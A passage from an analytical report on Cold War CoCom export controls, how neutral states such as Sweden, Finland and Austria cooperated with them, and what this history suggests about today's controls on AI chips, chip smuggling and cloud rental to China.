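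By the Pentagon's count, the programme brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents every year. In the early 1980s, these helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter alone had saved their radar and aviation industries about five years of development.

These are the best figures on leakage from CoCom countries because, according to The New York Times (1985), they came largely from internal Soviet documents. But the officials who wrote those documents had an interest in making the programme look successful. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, though it thought these estimates were conservative. The Pentagon was also arguing for tighter controls at the time, and alarming figures helped its case.

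The number of documents is especially easy to misread as evidence of leakage, because export controls on machines could not have kept the documents from the Soviets. About 90% were unclassified, and many came from public databases and scientific conferences. The hardware figures are better evidence, as is the Pentagon's finding that Western governments had probably placed some kind of control on about three-quarters of the acquisitions the Soviets valued most.

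According to the same records, Soviet agencies fully or partly filled only about a third of the commission's requests each year. The Pentagon took this as a strong sign that export controls, company security and counterintelligence were having an effect. That reading is reasonable, although some requests probably failed because they were too ambitious.

### How far behind the Soviets were, and why

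Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, and blamed this largely on Soviet acquisitions. The two estimates conflict on the size of the lead in the 1970s. Both also came from officials with a stake in the answer, since Mountain had run the policy he was judging and his successors wanted a tougher one.

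Lind and Mastanduno accept that export controls played some part, citing the economist Philip Hanson's conclusion that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But they mostly blame the Soviet economy for the lag. A factory manager who installed new technology risked missing the production quota. He also had little reason to take that risk, because he faced no competition and did not need to please customers. Foreign equipment often did little to improve the skills of the people using it. At one chemical plant, Soviet managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise.

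Copying also kept the Soviets behind. They reproduced an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept Intel's part number. But by the time engineers had copied a chip and built a factory to make it, Western companies had moved on to newer chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the lag to grow, because each generation of chips had more connections to trace and more manufacturing steps to master.

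Even the Pentagon, which had good reason to credit export controls for the Soviet lag, blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy. This makes the economic explanation fairly convincing. The controls and the economic weaknesses also reinforced each other, because a country that cannot make its own spare parts suffers more when it cannot buy them. Controls that slowed the Soviet Union might therefore do much less to a country with better factories.

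### What the controls cost

In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, written for the 1987 National Academies study, the consultant William Finan calculated that US national security controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985. He linked the lost exports to 188,000 fewer jobs. The $9.3 billion includes the cost of US controls that went beyond CoCom's but excludes costs to other CoCom members.

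| Component | Cost in 1985 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Companies' paperwork and compliance | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Licences denied | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

The largest item by far is lost trade within the West. A Swedish or Singaporean company might choose a Japanese machine over an American one to avoid asking Washington for permission to resell it. *Finding Common Ground*, a later National Academies study (1991), similarly found that controls the United States imposed alone seldom kept goods from communist countries, except in the increasingly rare cases where American companies had no real competitors.

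Finan called his total conservative because it left out long-term damage, such as customers who never came back. But it may be too high in other ways. He seems to count lost profits twice, since the profit on a lost export is already part of the lost sale. The Congressional Research Service (2000) adds that lost sales are a poor measure of economic cost, because the workers and factories that would have made the missing exports can often make something else.

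Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary who oversaw export controls, denounced the study and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. But the panel was hardly hostile to the military, since its chairman was a former Air Force chief of staff and its members included a former defence secretary, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

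In 1985 the Pentagon estimated that leaked technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year, and the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* used that figure to argue for strict controls. But the figure measures the cost of technology that got through. Even if it is roughly right, it could justify controls costing $9.3 billion only if they prevented a good deal of further leakage.

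### The pipeline dispute

Washington's most serious attempt to force its allies to follow its trade restrictions concerned equipment that CoCom allowed them to sell. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, and in 1982 it extended them to foreign companies that used American technology.

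European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister said that Washington had declared economic warfare on its allies. The European governments told companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union.

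American companies did worse. According to the Multinational Monitor (1987), Caterpillar lost a contract for 200 pipelaying machines worth about $100 million and could not win back its Soviet customers after Washington lifted the sanctions in November 1982. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, and Komatsu of Japan took most of the share it lost. Some of General Electric's European partners began looking for suppliers outside the United States or planned to make the parts themselves.

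In return, the allies agreed to Washington's request for a thorough review of trade with the East, and over the next few years CoCom updated its lists and tightened enforcement. The National Academies attribute this to a shared belief that Western technology was making the Soviet military more dangerous. The allies would accept stricter controls for that reason, but not to punish Moscow over Poland.

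This is the closest Cold War precedent for the August 2026 draft letter, and a discouraging one for anyone who wants to send such a letter. The governments that defied Washington relied on American troops for their defence, while most states in both AI coalitions depend on the United States much less. But complying in 1982 meant breaking contracts and giving up jobs, and a WAICO member would so far lose fairly little by leaving.

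### Lind and Mastanduno's three lessons

Based on CoCom, Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, expect American controls on China to spread, to leak and to divide the allies.

President Biden's officials promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Cold War officials had similar intentions, but their controls spread to more technologies, and Lind and Mastanduno give several reasons why. Civilian technology supports military power, so almost anything can look strategic. In 1976 an influential Pentagon report recommended controlling know-how as well as products, and argued that even ordinary commercial computers improved Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Presidents also used controls to punish Moscow for the trial of a dissident or the invasion of Afghanistan. No politician wanted to look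 soft, so the Pentagon was still defending controls on personal computers when people could buy them almost anywhere.

They see the same thing happening with China. In October 2023 the United States extended its chip licensing rules to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chip-making equipment to its export controls. Longer lists are harder to police and give allies more reasons to cheat.

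The pattern is real but has exceptions. CoCom lifted its controls on lower-level computers in the mid-1980s, after ten years of argument. Washington has also loosened its controls on China, first by allowing H20 chip sales again in 2025 and then by approving the more powerful H200. The H20 decision still supports the point about foreign policy, because Washington reportedly made it in exchange for Chinese minerals.

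Lind and Mastanduno argue that China will exploit leakage better than the Soviet Union did. Like the Soviet Union, China has smugglers and front companies, but it also has competitive companies that can use and improve what they obtain. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, cut off from the most advanced lithography machines, used older ones to make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone. In 2025 DeepSeek used fewer and weaker chips to train a model that rivalled American ones. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation.

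That last claim is the weakest part of their argument, because Chinese companies might have advanced even faster with unlimited chips. Lind and Mastanduno themselves cite an expert who estimated that a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more weakened chips to do the work of 1,000 of Nvidia's best. Having to buy three times as many chips is a serious handicap, even for a company that can afford it.

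They also argue that allies will be harder to hold together than they were in CoCom. Western Europe and Japan faced a nearby Soviet threat, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China is no direct military threat to the Netherlands or Germany, and it is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's members had regular meetings and a common list, while Washington now negotiates with each government separately. When persuasion fails, it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, a practice that caused much anger in 1982.

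Some former officials have proposed a new CoCom for technological democracies. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal regime would force governments to choose between the United States and China, or appear to. They think South Korea, for example, might decline to join. South Korea has since helped found Pax Silica, but that declaration leaves each member with its own export controls, so it does not test their prediction.

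### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

CoCom's members gave up little by restricting trade with the Soviet Union, which had few ways to hurt them in return. China can stop supplying minerals, as carmakers discovered in 2025, or shut foreign companies out of its huge market. This leverage makes joint controls on AI harder to sustain than CoCom's were, which supports Lind and Mastanduno's pessimism.

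Chipmaking technology may be easier to control because its suppliers are harder to replace. A Soviet buyer who could not get a milling machine in Japan could try France, and Komatsu was willing to replace Caterpillar. No other company can replace ASML in the same way, and almost every chip factory needs some American equipment or design software. By the National Academies' test, this is the unusual case in which even one country's controls can work. Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge the advantage but expect it to fade as China builds its own machines. Even so, a monopoly that lasts ten years could be decisive if AI keeps advancing at its present speed.

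Models are much easier to copy than the machines CoCom restricted. A stolen milling machine had to be shipped to Leningrad, and a stolen chip design was of little use without a factory. Anyone with the right hardware can run a copied model the same day. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, doesn't require stealing any files. CoCom's record therefore provides little evidence about whether governments could contain a model once its weights had leaked. The exception is that Soviet agencies did very well at collecting documents, the most easily copied items on their lists.

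Remote access to computing power has no real Cold War equivalent. A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without importing a chip, whereas the Soviets had to import a Japanese milling machine to use it. But a cloud provider can cancel the company's account. Toshiba Machine could refuse to send spare parts but could not switch off a machine already running in Leningrad.

The Soviet Union also offered third countries little advanced civilian technology that they could not buy more easily from the West, so a country that CoCom cut off had few good alternatives. Today, a country that loses access to American models can download Chinese ones. CoCom's history is therefore a better guide to controls on chips and chip-making equipment than to a contest over whose models the world uses.

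### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. In May 1990 the United States proposed cutting the industrial list to a "core list" of the most important items. According to the National Academies, Europeans welcomed the idea but wondered how far Washington would go. Many, especially in Germany, now saw the East as a market. The committee stopped work on 31 March 1994, as The IT Law Wiki records, and members kept its last list until they could agree on a replacement.

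CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much weaker. Its 42 participants share a control list and exchange information about their exports, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and no member can veto another's. The arrangement names no target countries. China, unlike Russia, has never joined.

Wassenaar was therefore of little use when Washington wanted to restrict China's access to chip technology, so American officials had to negotiate with the Netherlands, Japan and others one at a time. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, chemicals and lithography machines in the months between the American announcement and the allies' own rules.

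## How neutral and non-aligned states responded to CoCom

Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland had not agreed to the common list that CoCom's members used, and their companies bought Western technology, made some of their own and sold to the East. During the Korean War, the European neutrals supplied roughly half of what non-communist countries exported to socialist Europe, according to Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *No room for neutrality?*. A neutral country could resell American machines or build and sell similar ones. It could also weaken discipline inside CoCom, because European members did not want to ban exports that communist buyers could order from Sweden or Switzerland instead.

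The United States wanted neutral states to enforce CoCom rules they had no part in making. Most did, largely in secret. The United States got much of the control it wanted, and the neutral states kept their public neutrality and a good deal of their trade with the Eastern bloc.

The European neutrals stayed out of both military alliances, but they were market economies that traded mostly with the West. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in Belgrade in 1961, was a much larger group, mainly of former colonies in Asia and Africa. India and communist Yugoslavia were among its founders. After Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948, CoCom's leading members wanted it strong enough to resist Soviet pressure, so in 1951 the United States, Britain and France dropped most of their restrictions on trade with it.

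### The secret agreements of 1951

Sweden and Switzerland could have joined CoCom but refused. In October 1950 Sweden promised to prevent the re-export of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted Sweden to limit exports of its own products, so it delayed sales of strategic materials until Sweden gave way. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official and later UN Secretary-General, unofficially agreed with the American ambassador that Sweden would avoid selling its own strategic goods to communist countries where possible.

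The Swedish government told companies to refuse orders for goods on CoCom's lists unless it had approved the sale. It also told them to hide the real reason from customers by claiming a shortage of capacity or raw materials.

Switzerland first offered to hold its strategic exports at the level of 1949–50, so that it would not profit from other countries' restraint. Britain and France were satisfied, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases until Switzerland agreed to stricter limits. In July 1951, Switzerland promised in the oral Hotz-Linder agreement to cut many of these exports to an "essential" level. Its limits were still looser than CoCom's. The agreement did little damage to Swiss trade except in machinery, and the Swiss government ended it in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its lists.

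Fear of American retaliation explains much of this cooperation, though many people in these states also wanted to keep strategic goods from Moscow. A British diplomat suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and Finnish industrialists were mostly firm anti-communists. Sweden and the United States had plenty of room for a deal because, as the historian Birgit Karlsson (quoted by Jensen-Eriksen) found, Washington cared more about the contents of the policy and Sweden more about its form.

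Karlsson's comparison suggests that Denmark, inside CoCom, had a more independent trade policy than Sweden, outside it. Small members such as Denmark could join forces in the committee to block American proposals, while each neutral state had to negotiate with Washington alone and keep proving that it could be trusted. Polish buyers complained that the Swedes were "more Catholic than the Pope" after failing to get ball bearings from Sweden and getting them from NATO countries instead.

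### Sweden's leaks and its voluntary system

American pressure eased during détente and returned after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The 1976 Pentagon report that recommended controlling know-how had also proposed selling neutral countries only what the United States would sell to the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration did not go that far, but it took the warning about neutrals seriously. By 1983 the US Customs Service had 300 full-time agents working on Operation Exodus, its campaign against smuggling high technology to the East.

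Washington had some reason to be suspicious of Sweden. The computer company Datasaab had supplied the Soviet Union with an air traffic control system that contained American parts, and US investigators concluded that it had handed over more advanced technology than its export licence allowed. The affair embarrassed both the company and the Swedish government. A translated press digest in the CIA archive lists a November 1981 article from the business magazine Veckans Affärer that accused the government of breaking a technology pact with the United States.

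Persson and Ångquist (2024), in *Datasaabaffären och amerikansk exportkontrollpolitik*, compared Swedish and American accounts of the Datasaab affair. They concluded that each side's version largely reflected its own interests, and that the Reagan administration's wish for stricter controls shaped how it handled the case. This is a reason to be careful with claims about how much the Soviet Union gained, though not to doubt that the breach happened.

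In late 1983 Swedish officials helped to seize Richard Mueller's VAX computers. By March 1984 Sweden had its defence procurement agency checking whether companies "voluntarily" respected American conditions. US officials accepted Swedish licence applications only if the agency had approved them first. The government could still say that it had not joined an embargo, and companies could in theory refuse to take part, but those that refused would have struggled to buy controlled American technology.

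Sweden's civil emergency board said that an American embargo would push the country back into the "horse and carriage" era. The armed forces were also vulnerable. According to *The Firm, the Bank, and the Family* (2025), a history of the Wallenberg business dynasty and Swedish intelligence, the country's self-sufficiency in military equipment fell by around 20 percent from the 1960s to the 1980s as weapons became more complex. Sweden armed itself heavily to stay neutral, but the weapons made it more dependent on the West. Mörth and Sundelius (1993), in *Dealing with a High Technology Vulnerability Trap*, call this kind of relationship "adversarial interdependence".

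### Austria's re-export licences

Austria began the Cold War under partial Soviet occupation, but from 1948 its officials ran a system with the Americans to keep strategic goods from communist countries. Austria became independent and neutral in 1955. After it liberalised trade that December, the government could no longer monitor imports and exports closely.

In the 1980s, American officials suspected that technology was passing through Austria to the Soviet bloc. In 1984 they warned Austria that it would be left with only "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it tightened its re-export controls.

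Austria changed its foreign trade law in the mid-1980s. The new system relied on import certificates, in which the importing country's government takes responsibility for preventing diversion. The National Academies reported in 1987 that a company that had imported goods under such a certificate needed an Austrian licence to re-export them, and that it promised to respect the conditions the original exporting country had set. Austria could present this as holding companies to promises they had freely made, which was easier to reconcile with neutrality than an embargo of its own.

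The Austrian government restricted exports of Austrian-made goods only to prevent shortages or price swings, so a manufacturer could still sell the East a machine of its own design. Washington began to ease its licensing for Austria in December 1987, but it was slower to grant the more valuable privileges to Austria than to Switzerland and Finland.

### Finland's submersibles

Finland had the most to fear from Moscow, since it had a long border with the Soviet Union and had fought it twice during the Second World War. It was also the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet market in 1981. Jensen-Eriksen's *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (2019), based on Finnish government, police and company archives, found that Finland controlled its exports much more strictly than it admitted.

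The Finnish government already controlled trade with the Soviet Union. Official agreements set quotas, companies needed permission to export, and the central bank handled the payments. Officials could therefore turn down a sale without mentioning CoCom. They also had an economic reason to limit re-exports, because Western components cost hard currency and the Soviet Union paid in roubles that Finland could not convert.

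US officials wanted a clearer commitment from Finland. In March 1984, when the Finnish army tried to buy American night sights for anti-tank missiles, Richard Perle linked the purchase to Finnish re-exports. Yet US officials repeatedly told the Finns that no substantial leaks of classified technology were passing through Finland. Perle later explained that he could not easily get American and allied companies to obey the rules if communist buyers could switch to suppliers outside CoCom, so the pressure was partly about the example Finland set.

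The worst dispute concerned two small research submarines. In 1983 the Soviet Union asked Rauma-Repola, then Finland's largest exporter, to build vessels that could dive to six kilometres. The company told the CIA almost at once and, by its own estimate, met CIA officers about a dozen times between 1984 and 1986. The Americans asked many questions but did not object. They seem to have doubted that the planned steel hull would survive the pressure.

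In February 1986, when the vessels looked likely to work, the US government abruptly changed its position. American experts warned that the Soviet Union could use the vessels to cut undersea cables or remove the sensors that tracked its submarines. Perle admitted that information about the project had never reached the right people, meaning the Pentagon.

Rauma-Repola refused to break its contract. The American ambassador then told President Mauno Koivisto that Washington had frozen export licence applications for goods bound for Finland. Koivisto promised to stop re-exports of embargoed Western technology, but would not cancel the contract or ban sales of Finnish technology.

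Finland and the United States settled in June 1987. Rauma-Repola would deliver both vessels late and with reduced performance, and would accept no further orders. The two governments exchanged letters instead of signing a formal agreement. A senior Finnish diplomat had said that such an arrangement would not be legally binding but would have the "same significance" in practice.

The letters gave the most sensitive work to the Confederation of Finnish Industries, a private business association. Its staff checked export applications for controlled technology and were to warn the US embassy early about possible sales of Finnish goods as advanced as those CoCom controlled. The Finnish government could keep saying it had no power over exports of domestic technology.

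Finland gained easier access to American technology without having to give up its Soviet trade. Nokia, then a conglomerate selling telephone exchanges to the Soviet Union, greatly expanded its sales of communications equipment there during the 1980s. It limited the American components in those products, and its chief executive cultivated relationships with both Perle and a senior KGB officer in Helsinki. Rauma-Repola, however, built no more submersibles, although its head believed they could have become a major business.

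### Near-member treatment under section 5(k)

Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act made this kind of settlement attractive. Under the 1985 version, a country outside CoCom could receive the same licensing treatment as a member if it adopted comparable controls. American exporters could then ship many goods there without applying for a licence each time. People in the trade called this "Gold Card" status.

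CoCom's members wanted a cooperating country to do five things: issue import certificates and confirm deliveries, control re-exports of goods from CoCom countries, control its own exports of listed goods, help with checks before and after shipment, and cooperate on enforcement, including in free-trade zones. The United States granted its benefits in stages as a country put these measures into effect. The National Academies recorded the dates up to late 1990.

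| Country | First benefit | Licence decisions normally within 15 days | General licence for goods that needed only notice to CoCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | August 1987 | July 1989 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | None | None |
| Finland | August 1987 | August 1987 | July 1989 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | None | None |
| Austria | December 1987 | March 1988 | Expected by end of 1990 |

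Sweden's early date is misleading because Sweden received only three benefits. A National Academies panel considered two of them outdated by 1990, and Sweden received none of the four that the panel thought had significant value. This helps explain why Swedish officials complained to Washington when they found that Sweden was in a weaker position than Finland and Switzerland.

The arrangement suited neutral countries because they did not have to join CoCom, attend its meetings or sign a treaty. The United States rewarded them by changing its own regulations, so Moscow had little to protest about in public. The scheme also made the neutrals compete with one another, since a Swedish company was at a disadvantage if its Finnish rival could get American parts faster.

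But the reward under Section 5(k) was largely relief from a burden that the United States had created. Other CoCom members rarely restricted sales of listed dual-use goods to neutral countries, so they had no comparable privilege to offer. Companies that needed American products therefore benefited most from Section 5(k).

Threats produced quick promises in 1951 and again in the early 1980s because these countries needed American goods, but the promises were often narrow, like Austria's rule on re-exports. Graded rewards gave governments a reason to go further, extending their controls to domestic products and letting officials check where goods had gone. South Korea, for example, signed a memorandum with Washington in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the first benefits were due only in late 1990.

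Threats and incentives are hard to separate in practice. American officials froze Finland's licences while offering the Gold Card, and the offer would have been worth much less if Washington had not been able to withhold the goods. Jensen-Eriksen judges that incentives mattered at least as much as threats in the Finnish case. This seems right about the form of the settlement, since Finland had turned down similar proposals from Denmark and West Germany, which could offer and threaten less.

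### India and the Cray supercomputer

India was a harder case for American officials than the European neutrals. They had the usual fear that technology would be diverted to the Soviet Union, which supplied most of India's weapons. But India had also tested a nuclear device in 1974, so they worried about what India itself might do with advanced technology. Because CoCom did not embargo India, the restrictions on technology exports to it were mainly American policy.

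In 1984 and 1985, India and the United States worked out a memorandum of understanding in which India gave assurances about how it would use and protect sensitive American technology. The Commerce Department also required Indian import certificates for some goods, as the National Academies noted in 1987. India made these promises without leaving the Non-Aligned Movement or ending its friendship treaty with Moscow.

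The assurances did not settle how much India could buy. It wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray, partly to forecast the monsoon. But a computer that can simulate the atmosphere can also help design nuclear weapons and missiles, and US agencies argued for a long time over which model to allow and how to monitor its use. In 1987 Washington approved the Cray X-MP/14, which was less powerful than the X-MP/24 India had requested.

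India also decided to build its own supercomputer. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine used many cheaper processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time, instead of a few very fast ones.

The dispute over the Cray strengthened the political case for PARAM, which gave India valuable skills and another source of computing power. Indian accounts often present the project as proof that denial leads to independence, but the PARAM 8000, though built in India, ran on imported chips from Inmos, a company founded in Britain. It was also not a straightforward replacement for a Cray, because programmers had to rewrite their software to divide the work among its processors.

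### A research institute near Vienna

Neutral countries could also offer the two blocs somewhere to work together. In October 1972, scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Austria gave it a former palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. The members were academies and similar bodies, not governments, so researchers could cooperate without a treaty between the superpowers. The researchers studied problems both blocs had, such as energy supply, food and pollution.

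IIASA's neutral location did not protect it from the rivalry. The Reagan administration withdrew US government support at the end of 1982, amid budget cuts and concern about Soviet espionage. The US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private scholarly society, took its place. This let American scientists keep working at Laxenburg, though with less money and no official backing.

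The institute's best-known contribution to diplomacy was its work on acid rain. IIASA researchers built a computer model called RAINS that estimated how sulphur from one country's power stations would damage forests and lakes in another, and the cost of preventing this damage. European governments used the model to negotiate a protocol on sulphur emissions, which they signed in 1994.

The RAINS model gave negotiators from East and West a common set of calculations, which they might not have accepted from a laboratory in either superpower. Its subject was also easier than most security problems, because sulphur crossed borders in both directions and the model had no obvious military use. The Cold War had also ended by the time governments signed the protocol.

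### Compliance, substitution and transit

Governments and large companies usually complied with CoCom's controls in private because they had Western business to protect. Smaller traders had less to lose, so a neutral government could cooperate with Washington in good faith while some of its citizens supplied Moscow. In the early 1950s, Czechoslovakia tried to buy through Switzerland and Sweden what CoCom members would no longer sell it. In 1979, the Finnish security police believed that "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology were travelling through Finland, partly through small companies. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale as unusual because the sellers did not go through a third country.

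Secret compliance was also hard to enforce in court. A Finnish court convicted two businessmen of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union. In 1991 Finland's Supreme Court overturned the verdict because Finland had never committed to CoCom's rules. The men paid fines for breaking Finnish export regulations instead.

Building substitutes for restricted technology was less common, and it took time and money. India, which took this route, had a large state research programme and a clear grievance. Nokia's effort to use fewer American parts was a cheaper form of the same response, and probably more typical for a company.

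These cases cannot show how a state would behave if the rival bloc offered equally good technology. The European neutrals already leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union could not have replaced the American components they needed. The evidence is also uneven. The Finnish archives show both sides' bargaining in detail, but much of what happened in other countries remains secret or is known only from participants' accounts.

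Washington asked these countries to control particular goods and let them keep up the appearance of neutrality. It did not make them leave a rival organisation. The draft letter of August 2026 is about membership itself, so a government could not satisfy it by exchanging confidential letters and privately asking its exporters to comply.

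## Does bloc pressure slow the spread of AI today?

No government has yet lost its place in either AI coalition, so nobody can directly measure how exclusion affects the spread of AI. The closest evidence comes from US export controls on chips, which Washington has tightened and loosened several times since 2022. So far, the controls have left China short of advanced chips, even though many still get through. They have done very little to stop Chinese models from spreading to other countries.

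### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing power that Chinese companies get through various routes. It measures the total in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source | Middle estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
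| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers have produced. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models reached almost the same number.

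By the middle estimates, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The controls therefore left two large routes open, but China still ended up with a small share of the world's supply.

The unit doesn't measure memory, so it understates what some chips can do. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, which makes it much better at answering users' questions than its score indicates.

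### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the trade from both the supply side and the demand side.

For the export method, Epoch listed public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The allegations total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for unnoticed smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the trade had become public. For the dealer method, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The export method gave about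 530,000 H100 equivalents and the dealer method about 700,000, and Epoch blended the results.

The two methods agree fairly well, but they rest on little hard evidence. Supermicro and a Singapore company, Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged chips, and most of the allegations remain unproven in court. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia processors the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but some could be elsewhere. Epoch based its assumption about detection partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

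According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, although countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

Even when chips are smuggled past export controls, the controls can reduce the number of working chips a Chinese buyer gets for the same money. Epoch notes that smuggled hardware may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of it.

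### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them, and until November 2026 this was generally legal. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 chips of the same generation. Japan helped found Pax Silica that month, but the declaration contained no instruction for Japanese companies to refuse such customers.

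Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower number comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. The upper number is the capacity that cloud companies could rent out after serving American AI labs, so it is the most Chinese companies could rent, and isn't evidence that they rent that much.

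Rented chips in distant data centres are probably useful for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much good for such runs, because of the delay in communicating with a distant data centre, but chips mostly exchange data within the same site during training.

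### Licensed chips that China turned away

Washington has also tried to sell chips to China openly. President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity delivered so far was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

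Beijing was a large part of the reason. By August it was issuing import licences case by case and requiring each company to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Companies could hardly meet that requirement and also satisfy American regulators, who required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

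Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but the company said in November that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

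That last number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for the similar H100, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

Still, the episode helps separate two causes of China's chip shortage. The shortage looked like Washington's doing while Washington refused to sell, but once it offered the H200 and Beijing held the chip back, part of the shortage was China's own choice.

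### The rule issued before the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November 2026, the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, the US government issued a rule against renting computing power. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies if the data centre supplies companies from other countries under US arms embargoes.

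The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. INF Tech's cluster would be far above it. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers at this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

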